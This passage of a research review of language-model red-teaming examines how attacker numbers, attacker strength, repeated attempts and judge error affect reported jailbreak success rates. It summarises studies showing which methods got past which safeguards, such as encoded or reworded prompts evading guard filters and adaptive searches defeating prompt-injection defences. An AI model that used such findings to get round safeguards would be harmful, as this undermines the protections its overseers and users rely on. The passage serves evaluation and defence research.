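With both rates at 0.74 and φ at 0.62, both runs would fail on 0.07 + 0.12, or 19%, of behaviours. Two runs of the same attack would thus break 81%, 7 points more than one run. A different attacker with a similar budget should have to add more than 7 points before anyone attributes the gain to variety.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a second kind of attack, in which an attacker model reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. They ran both attacks three times on each of the 100 behaviours, giving 300 paired results. With no safeguard, the attacker model succeeded in 67 of the 300, and the genetic search also succeeded in 61 of those. Adding the attacker model raised coverage from 74% to 76%, a smaller gain than another run of the search would have brought. But the comparison is unfair to the attacker model, which evaluated only 24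 candidates per behaviour, a thirtieth as many as the search.

The correlation (φ) between the two attacks was low, between 0.07 and 0.21 depending on the safeguard, but this does not prove that they break different behaviours. φ cannot come close to 1 when one attack succeeds far more often than the other. With no safeguard, it was 0.21 even though the search also broke 61 of the 67 behaviours that the attacker model broke. If the search had broken all 67, φ would still have been only 0.32. Alotaibi and Ahmed interpret these correlations cautiously for this reason. Counting the behaviours that only the added attack broke avoids the problem.

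The results changed completely when a guard model, a separate model that screens prompts and replies, protected the target.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker model | At least one of the two | Added by the attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% | 2 points |
| Standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 76% | 1 point |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% | 18 points |

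A developer who tested the study's seven safeguards only with the genetic search would conclude that the guard model was by far the best and that the standing instruction was useless. Testing only with the attacker model would instead put the instruction first and show the guard model to be hardly better than no safeguard. The attacker model's small budget may explain the instruction's good result, but it can't explain the guard model's poor one, because the attacker model did much better against the guard than the genetic search did with far more tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard recognises the search's stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the attacker model rewrites the request into something that looks harmless.

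This is strong evidence that a variety of attackers helps. It also shows that an attacker's contribution depends on the target. The attacker model added almost nothing to the search against the bare model but produced most of the successes against the guarded one.

Some of the apparent variety between attackers is due to chance. On Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily, the genetic search broke only about 15% of behaviours per run, and φ between runs averaged 0.30. By the same formula, two runs would break about 23%. An evaluator who did not know that both runs used the same program might well conclude that they came from two complementary attackers. The three φ estimates in the average ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so even this baseline is unreliable when successes are rare.

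### When a hundred attempts are really one

A single attacker's attempts can also vary in how much they differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, discovered by accident that their 100 attempts per behaviour with an encoded request were in effect one attempt repeated. The encoding always produced the same prompt, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Each reply looked normal on its own, but the replies differed only because of tiny numerical variations in the server.

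They recommend counting the distinct replies to each behaviour, taking the median over behaviours, and dividing it by the number of attempts. A score near 1 means that the replies varied. After they raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the experiments, their main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low score does not always indicate a problem, because a filter that blocks a prompt returns the same refusal every time. The score also does not measure whether the prompts varied, since replies can differ even when the attacker keeps sending the same prompt.

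They then held the number of attempts fixed and changed the variety. Each result below is the number of behaviours, out of 100, for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. The self-check is SAGE, a defence that prompts the target to assess the request before answering it. The filter is LlamaGuard-3, a separate model that reads the prompt and blocks it or lets it through.

| Request | Prompt across the 100 attempts | No defence | Self-check | Filter |
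|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Identical | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | Reworded each time | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Encoded | Identical | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded | Reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Against the filter, rewording the encoded request raised the number of broken behaviours from 13 to 57 with no extra attempts. This is the clearest evidence that variety can matter apart from the number of attempts. Against the self-check, encoding the request raised the number from 7 to 67, and rewording it raised the number only to 74, an increase within the margin of error.

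The self-check results count against the view that extra attempts add little without variety. A single attempt with the encoded prompt succeeded about 5% of the time, but a hundred attempts with the same prompt broke 67% of behaviours. Repetition worked because the target produces its verdict and its answer in one randomly worded reply, so each attempt gets a new verdict. When the team removed the randomness in a separate run, the number of behaviours broken fell from 59 to 16 under the self-check, but only from 96 to 83 with no defence.

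The filter, by contrast, nearly always gave the same prompt the same verdict. It blocked the encoded prompt on all 100 attempts for 86 behaviours, let it through every time for 10, and varied for only 4. Whether an attacker should repeat a prompt or change it therefore depends largely on whether the defence makes a new decision each time. (The results in the table come from one target and one judge, and many of the successes were mild. Of the 67 behaviours broken under the self-check, only 24 drew a reply with details that someone could use.)

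This also affects how to read the union of eleven attacks in *Blind, Not Weak*, by largely the same team. The target models always chose the most likely next word, so sending the same prompt again would have changed little. Nearly all the gain from combining the attacks must have come from the differences between them. An attacker facing a product whose replies vary randomly would also have gained something by repeating the best attack.

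To succeed, an attack must get past the filter and then draw a harmful reply from the target. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared using the same encoded prompt with using 100 randomly garbled versions of the plain request. The filter let through 13.2% of the encoded attempts and only 2.6% of the garbled ones, yet at least one garbled prompt got through for 53 behaviours, compared with 14 for the encoded prompt. The target then gave a harmful reply for 16 of the 53 and 13 of the 14. Variety got many more behaviours past the filter, but the final totals were almost equal.

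The kind of variety also matters. Garbling and rewording each typically produced 100 distinct prompts per behaviour. LlamaGuard-3 let through at least one garbled prompt for 53 behaviours and at least one reworded prompt for 86. For WildGuard, which received the prompts after a program had tidied up their capitals and spacing, the figures were 93 for garbling and 67 for rewording. The team had predicted that rewording would do better against both filters. The number of distinct prompts did not show which set was more varied in the way that mattered, and the number of people in a human team, or of models in a group of attackers trained to differ, may be no more informative.

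## The view that attacker strength matters more than attacker numbers

A group of attackers can't break a behaviour that none of its members can break. On this view, a developer learns more from one very strong attacker than from a hundred ordinary ones, however varied, because the ordinary ones mostly fail where the strong one succeeds. Strength can mean a more capable attacker model, more computing power or better knowledge of the defence.

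### Attackers and targets of unequal capability

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 500 pairings of different families, sizes and levels of capability. The attackers wrote prompts much as human red-teamers do. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's capability, but dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with attackers' scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, which may mean that persuasion is part of the skill. Panfilov and colleagues urge developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

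The curve that relates success to the capability gap is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If d is the attacker's capability minus the target's, the standard formula is

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

Here m is the gap at which half the behaviours break, and k sets how steep the curve is. Each step up in the attacker's capability multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by e^k. If e^k is ten, one step raises an attacker's success rate from 9% to 50% in the middle of the curve. For an attacker far below the target's level, the same step raises it only from 0.01% to 0.1%, a change that a test of ordinary size would not detect.

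The straight line and the sigmoid are compatible because each target has its own sigmoid, centred at a different level of attacker capability. The average of many such curves is close to a straight line over the middle of the range.

A hypothetical example shows what the curve implies for a crowd of attackers. An attacker as capable as the target breaks half the behaviours, and each step up in attacker capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. The last column assumes that attackers succeed independently of one another.

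| Attacker's level | Share of behaviours one attacker breaks | Attackers needed to break half |
|---|---|---|
| One step above the target | 91% | 1 |
| Equal to the target | 50% | 1 |
| One step below | 9% | 8 |
| Two steps below | 1% | 70 |
| Three steps below | 0.1% | 694 |

The number of attackers needed grows about tenfold with each step, so numbers are an inefficient substitute for strength. They can still substitute for it if the attackers are independent, because a sigmoid never reaches zero and a large enough group will eventually succeed on every behaviour. If the attackers all succeed on the same behaviours, 694 of them do no better than one, and the curve doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. The claim that no number of weak attackers equals a strong one therefore also requires evidence that weak attackers fail on the same behaviours.

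### Do weak attackers fail in the same places?

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine target models in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply received the highest harm rating. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 63 of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on 9. Together the four succeeded on 68. A tester with only DeepSeek-R1 would have found nearly all of these, although the other three attackers succeeded on five of the seven requests it missed. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, the four together succeeded on 2 of the 70.

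These results support the view that attacker strength matters, but they fit less well with the idea that general capability determines that strength. Qwen3 235B is a large model, but it failed, mainly because it revealed its plans to its targets and sometimes lost track of its role as the attacker. Among the targets, attacks failed on about two thirds of the requests against Llama 3.1 70B but succeeded on 90% against the newer DeepSeek-V3. The capability gap between attacker and target may predict success well across hundreds of pairings but poorly for any single pairing.

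The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives more direct evidence on overlap. It compared jailbreaks that experts had assembled from a fixed set of techniques with random combinations from the same set. The experts' jailbreaks had a higher average success rate on every model, and the gains were usually largest where the random combinations already did best. On the two most susceptible models, Grok and Gemini, ranking the ten combinations of model and subject area by success rate gave almost the same order for both approaches (rank correlation 0.93).

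Weak and strong attackers seem to find the same things hard, which limits what a crowd can add. But this also counts against the claim that strong attackers find different kinds of failure. The experts appear to have exploited known weak points more reliably, though they drew on the same techniques and so had little chance to do anything else. Averages over whole subject areas can also hide differences between individual behaviours.

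### Will people fall behind?

Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to forecast that people will become less effective attackers if models keep improving and human ability stays where it is. Because the curve is a sigmoid, the decline would be slow while people are far more capable than their targets and steep as the targets catch up.

Some later evidence points toward this view. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute attack leading models to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards in general. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The experts still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

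However, the increase doesn't confirm the explanation. The announcement presents the increase as a sign of better safeguards, and a developer can slow down an expert by adding a filter without making the model more capable. Human attackers' abilities can also change, since they can use a model as an assistant.

Newer models are not always harder to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* includes a simple attack that tries to persuade the target in one message, without feedback or search. It succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, its success rate came within a percentage point of that of a full search that builds on the target's replies. The strongest attack also differed from target to target. This makes it hard to express an attacker's strength as the single number that the capability curve requires.

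### Spending more computing power on one attack

A developer can also strengthen an attacker by letting it search for longer, without changing the model behind it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They attacked models from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

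Most of the experiments used models that sort inputs into two classes. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the less harmful of two conversations and checking whether two passwords match. An attack added text to an input the model had classified correctly, and it succeeded if the model then misclassified the input.

Success rose smoothly with computing power. Howe and colleagues describe the rise with a straight line that relates the logarithm of the odds to the logarithm of the computing power C, which is the same as

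ASR / (1 − ASR) = B × C^a

where B and a are constants for a given attack, target and task. A tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by 10^a. If a were 0.5, an attack with a 1% success rate would reach about 9% with a hundred times the computing power and 50% with ten thousand times. When success is rare, the success rate itself grows as C^a. When it is common, the failure rate shrinks as C^(−a), a power law like the one that Hughes and colleagues found for repeated attempts.

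The resemblance arises partly because attackers use much of the computing power to try more candidate texts. One of the three attacks in the study drew random text repeatedly, without learning from earlier tries, and it also improved with more computing power. The smooth curves therefore don't prove that a stronger attacker beats a more persistent one.

Howe and colleagues also found that larger models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Training on attacked examples helped much more than increasing model size, and five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%.

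Attackers still had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computing power spent on this training, the attacker could keep its success rate at 2% by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually need less computing power than attack if the trend continues.

It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. It applies most directly to the filters around them, many of which are classifiers. To jailbreak the chatbot itself, an attacker must get it to write harmful content, which takes much more than making a classifier choose the wrong one of two labels. The study's only jailbreak test used Qwen2.5 models that their developer had trained to follow instructions, and a language model judged the replies. Larger models were consistently more robust in this test, probably because they had also had safety training. Howe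 and colleagues saw behaviour similar to the classifiers' but call for tests on a wider range of models that write free text.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The best-known evidence for the importance of attacker strength comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence allowed 2% of attacks in a test with fixed prompts and 96% under the adaptive attack.

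Eight of the defences protect agents from prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues tested seven of these by adding them to several models. The results below are for two of those models. The fixed test used one standard attack text, and the adaptive attack was an automated search that could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
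|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the undefended model got a perfect score on the fixed test, as did every defence, so a developer could not have used the test to tell whether any of the defences worked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed test showed 0% attack success against both PIGuard and MELON, although the search got past MELON considerably more often than PIGuard.

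These gaps overstate the effect of adapting, because the search also had far more tries. Successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Nasr and colleagues did not give the fixed approach a comparable number of attempts, and the results from random garbling show that repetition alone can achieve a lot. Their attack on MELON, with a Llama model as the agent, gives a cleaner comparison. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence and in 95% with full information about how it worked.

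Adapting an attack used to take a specialist's time, but *Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents can now devise attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones.

The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its query limit. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that appeared in both the contest and the automated tests, while every scenario had at least one participant who succeeded.

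### The best of n attackers

That last result suggests an objection to this view. Strength and numbers are not really alternatives, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a strong attacker. Even if only the best attacker matters, it may take a large pool to find one that strong.

The size of this effect depends on how skill varies. Let F(s) be the share of the population whose skill is below s. If a developer recruits n attackers at random, the chance that all of them fall below s is F(s)^n. When skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(s) is just s, and the expected skill of the best recruit works out as

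1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

One recruit has an expected skill of 0.5. The best of ten has an expected skill of 0.91 and the best of a hundred 0.99, so most of the gain comes from the first ten recruits.

A normal distribution of attacker skill is more realistic than an even spread with a firm ceiling. Suppose the average attacker is two steps below the earlier invented target, and one standard deviation of skill equals one step. Each step of capability still multiplies the odds by ten.

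| Attackers recruited | Expected skill of the best, in standard deviations above average | Share of behaviours an attacker with that skill breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 95% |

Each tenfold increase in recruits adds less to the best attacker's skill than the one before (1.54, then 0.97, then 0.73). But attack success rises most between 10 and 100 recruits, because the best attacker overtakes the target in that range, where the sigmoid is steepest. A developer who tested with only ten recruits would have little warning of this jump.

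In the same model, recruiting from a stronger population can have about the same effect as recruiting ten times as many attackers. If the population's average strength is one step higher, the best of ten attackers breaks about 78% of behaviours, roughly the same share as the best of a hundred from the original population.

All of this depends on attackers varying in skill. A thousand copies of the same attacker model have the same skill, so they only add attempts. If skill has a longer tail than the bell curve, with a few people far above the rest, the skill of the best attacker rises faster as the pool grows. A small pool is also more likely to miss those few people, and the rarer they are, the larger the pool must be to include one.

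Of the four attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, one chosen at random would have succeeded on an average of 65% of the requests. The better of two chosen at random would have averaged 86%, the best of three 89%, and the best of all four 90%. A second attacker helped mostly when the first was Qwen3, the weakest of the four. Together the four reached 97% because they succeeded on somewhat different requests, a gain that a calculation based on the best attacker alone leaves out.

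The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran shows a larger difference of the same kind. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, more than the automated search, but the search beat the other two. All the participants together succeeded in 100%. Some of the extra 25 points may be due to even stronger participants who attempted only some of the scenarios, and some to the number of attempts. More attempts might also have helped the search, which ran only once per scenario. Its results varied a great deal from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have raised its score.

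## The view that reported success rates cannot settle the question

The results of Nasr and colleagues' contest do not show whether its participants or the automated search would have found more with equal effort. Sceptics hold that most comparisons between attackers have a similar defect, and that a success rate may rise as attackers join a test for reasons unrelated to their ability. The added attackers may bring more attempts, or they may give an unreliable judge more chances to report a false success.

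### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, drawing on statistics and the social sciences. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets a harmful reply to a certain kind of request. To define that quantity, a researcher has to state what counts as success, which requests matter, how common each kind of request is, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has.

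On this view, success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). The analogy given is a medical study that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. More patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be worthless.

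The published comparison of 392 responses per goal with a single response fails the first condition. The method with 392 responses succeeded on 89% of goals, and the method with one response succeeded on 31%. But a goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

The original study attributed much of its result to the settings that control how a model chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate with one response per request stayed near 20% under almost all settings. Only the best-of-49 rate rose markedly with temperature. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly on others where it had been almost zero, which was enough to make at least one success in 49 tries noticeably more likely on those requests.

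Chouldechova's team found a similar problem in a published evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. Its researchers had tried each method about 50 times per request, but had sent the plain request only once. When Chouldechova's team sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so this comparison isn't strictly fair either, but it suggests that many elaborate methods did no better than repeating the plain request. A study that compares one attacker with a hundred, and allows each person the same number of attempts, has the same flaw, because the group gets a hundred times as many attempts in total.

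The requests in that evaluation were also a poor measure of safety. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them when asked plainly, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. One supposedly harmful request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A large group of attackers would eventually get models to comply with nearly all such requests without finding anything dangerous.

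### How judges distort a comparison

Even with the right requests and equal tries, the judge can create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate per attempt, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the researcher should expect to measure is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed on half of all attempts against each of two targets, and a judge classifies about 80% of each target's answers correctly. The measured success rates are 60% for the first target and 46% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the first target's harmless answers and 16% of the second's. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't make success rates comparable, because the mix of errors can differ between targets.

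Two kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe way that Claude 2.1 answered for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks can also cause judging errors. Some add gibberish to a request, which may lead to confused replies that a judge counts as harmful. A more varied group of attackers may therefore cause more varied judging errors.

Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score 1,040 answers to attacks, 48 of which people had identified as real successes. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 real successes, so the judges disagreed about most of the real successes. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 harmless answers, but its total of 58 flagged answers still gave a success rate of 5.6%, fairly close to the true 4.6%. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one judge's five-point scale,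 counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

Some widely used tools do much worse. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that attacks a model automatically and reports success rates. The paper compared the verdicts of Garak's built-in judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, with those of a language model on about 23,000 prompts and answers from three target models. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In the worst category they disagreed on 97%, so a reader would learn almost nothing about the target from that category's success rate.

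### False successes accumulate

Judge errors do most damage when a test counts a behaviour as broken after a single success. If a judge wrongly reports success in 0.1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

This is the formula for real attacks with f in place of p. At 1,000 attempts it gives 63%.

Suppose a target never fails, and each attacker makes 20 attempts on each behaviour. The last three columns below give the share of behaviours that would appear broken under each of three judges.

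| Attackers | Attempts per behaviour | Judge wrong on 0.01% of harmless answers | Judge wrong on 0.1% | Judge wrong on 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 37% |
| 10 | 200 | 2% | 18% | 99% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 18% | 86% | 100% |

An analyst could fit a smooth curve to any of these columns and conclude that success grows predictably with the number of attackers. The 2.3% false-positive rate is realistic, because the *AI Security Leaderboard* measured that rate for its own judge, which flags an answer only if three automated checks all agree.

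The table assumes that the judge's errors are random. If its 0.1% error rate came entirely from one behaviour in a thousand that it always misreads, extra attempts would add no further false successes. Real judges presumably fall between these two cases, so the table is closer to a worst case. The exception is a test in which attackers see the verdicts, because they can reuse whatever wording fooled the judge, and the error rate may rise with further attempts.

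The same judge also missed 23.6% of real successes, but if the misses are random, an attacker who keeps trying needs only about 1.3 times as many attempts to get a success recorded. A judge can therefore understate the success rate in a short test but overstate it in a long one.

False positives also distort the results of robust targets most. With that judge's error rates, a target with a true failure rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 3%, and three quarters of the recorded successes would be false. A target with a true failure rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 39%, and nearly all of the recorded successes would be real. The measured rates would differ by a factor of 13 instead of the true factor of 50.

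### What checking can repair

People can correct a judge's false positives by reviewing every answer it flags, as Hughes and colleagues did for their 10,000 attempts per behaviour. This is practical when successes are rare. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), human review cut one attack's success rate from 36.7% to 11.7%. To find successes that the judge missed, people also have to read a sample of the answers it rejected.

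Human reviewers also make mistakes. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, red-teamers labelled 600 answers and disagreed with the automated judge on 84. When reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts, they overturned 18 of the human labels, including all five successes first recorded by people against GPT-5.5. The team did not re-examine the answers on which the judge and the first reviewer had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain, and the published error rates are probably a little too favourable. The reviewers were also not experts in weapons or cyberattacks, and the team did not test whether the instructions counted as successes would work.

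A second automated judge is cheaper. If two judges each independently wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, both would flag the same harmless answer only once in a million. Language models probably share many misreadings, though, so the real gain is smaller. Requiring both judges to agree also increases misses. If each independently missed 23.6% of real successes, this requirement would raise the miss rate to 42%.

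Erez and colleagues used another language model as a referee to decide which judge was more reliable in each attack category. This raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the referee, from 72% to 89%. The improvement therefore depends on the referee's accuracy, which the team checked against human labels.

Testers can also send the successful prompt again. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports generating 384 attacks and running each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. Many attacks almost never worked and others worked often, which a single run of each would have obscured. Repetition can separate a reliable attack from a lucky one, but failure to repeat a success doesn't disprove it. A prompt that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. Repeated success also doesn't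 show that the judge is right, since it may misclassify the same kind of answer every time.

### Four measures in current use

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 54 models by the chance that one attempt gets past their safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. In its mid-November 2026 reports, one attempt at chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

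These figures don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. Over 50 attempts per request, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% would become 51% if all requests were equally hard, but would stay at 1.4% if a few requests always succeeded and the rest never did. For Gemini 4 Neon, the range is 5.7% to 95%. The ranges overlap, so the order of the two models could reverse.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In one set of totals from its public contests, Gray Swan counts every message from a user as an attempt. On that basis, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, while 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A ten-message conversation that ends in success counts as one success in ten attempts, so the attacker looks weaker than one who gets the same result with a single message. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3%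 against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* measures the cost of a reliable jailbreak instead. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built it from a toolkit of 67 known techniques that a program can combine. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro around the start of July 2026 and the other three models in the table two weeks later.

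| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The 75% requirement largely prevents false successes from accumulating, because a combination that never works would need 54 false successes out of 72 to qualify. But it makes missed successes more serious. If the judge misses 23.6% of real successes and counts 2.3% of failures as successes for every combination, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

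The dollar figures also depend heavily on how the team defines cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the public announcement, gives $24 as the price of a break in Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, which is apparently the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report's estimate is $206. It assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and gains less from near-duplicate jailbreaks than from different ones. An attacker who skips the eight-request trial would pay $954.

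Where the team found no universal jailbreak, it calculated a lower limit on the cost of finding one. The limit allows for 0.3% of combinations working, because at that rate 1,000 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. It is the same $14,200 for every model and area in which nothing worked, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to attackers who draw combinations at random from the same toolkit. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it expects to be more effective against the most robust models.

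Other testers report success within k attempts. The UK AI Security Institute tested one attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters around a model, using a set of harmful questions. The average score was 25.5%, and it rose to 39.9% when only the best of 50 attempts at each question counted. But the 50 attempts don't include the about 660,000 queries, costing roughly $330, that were needed to find the attack.

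Time to first success includes the work of finding an attack if timing starts when that work begins. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models that the institute tested. The measure also depends on the number of attackers. If every expert has the same constant hourly chance of success and needs 7 hours on average, ten experts working independently will get their first success after an average of 42 minutes. The average total work is still 7 person-hours, so a study should report person-hours as well as elapsed time.

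None of the four measures shows how much an attacker gains from a success. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

### Can an imperfect measure still rank targets?

Developers often need to know only which of two targets is safer. An imperfect measure may be good enough for that if the attackers, the budget and the judge stay the same. MLCommons, an industry consortium, applies this idea by scoring each system with and without attacks, using identical judges, and reporting the difference. (The difference alone can mislead. A system that gives safe answers 60% of the time normally and 55% under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 85%, but is less safe in both conditions.)

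The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the idea some support. Grok 4.5 was weakest and Gemini 3.1 Pro next weakest with both random and expert combinations, and changing the settings of the cost formula did not alter the order. The gap between them was much less stable. Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro with random combinations, but only 1.7 times as many with expert ones.

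Recalculating costs from the same verdicts can't reveal whether the judge treats targets differently, so the team also measured the judge's errors by model. The judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0% from Grok 4.3, and missed 24.7% and 23.0% of real successes. If 10% of attempts really succeeded against each model, the judge would report success rates of 11.7% and 10.4%. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between the weakest and strongest models. The team also labelled 100 answers each from the robust models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes, so the judge's miss rate on such models is unknown.

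Rankings of similar targets are less reliable. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. Attackers that are too weak can make targets look equal, as in the fixed test on GPT-5 Mini, where every defence scored perfectly. Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the attacks ADV-LLM and random garbling.

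The number of attempts is harder to hold fixed in a study of attacker numbers, because recruiting more people usually increases it. If one attacker makes 1,000 attempts per behaviour and a hundred attackers make ten each, false successes should inflate both results by similar amounts, provided the judge is equally accurate on both sets of answers. If each of the hundred makes 1,000 attempts, false successes alone could make the group appear more successful than the single attacker.

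### What a study of attacker numbers must hold fixed and report

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct these problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed records. A study that compares smaller and larger groups of attackers should therefore hold the following fixed:

- the exact version of the target, including its filters and temperature
- the list of behaviours and a written definition of success for each
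- the judge, its instructions and its cutoff
- the total number of attempts on each behaviour, with a separate comparison if the researchers also want to know what extra attempts add
- what attackers know about the defence, whether they see replies and verdicts, and whether they can share methods

It should also report:

- a record of every attempt, with the attacker, behaviour, order and verdict, so that others can calculate whichever measure they need
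- how the researchers found and paid the attackers, how unevenly the attackers spread their effort, and how many gave up
- what counts as one attempt, and how many queries attackers used to develop their methods beforehand
- the judge's false positives and misses, measured on human-labelled answers for each target and each kind of attack
- how often each success recurred when someone sent the same prompt again
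- results from plain requests repeated the same number of times, and from the best single attacker given the whole group's budget

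## Whether success keeps rising at very large numbers of attempts

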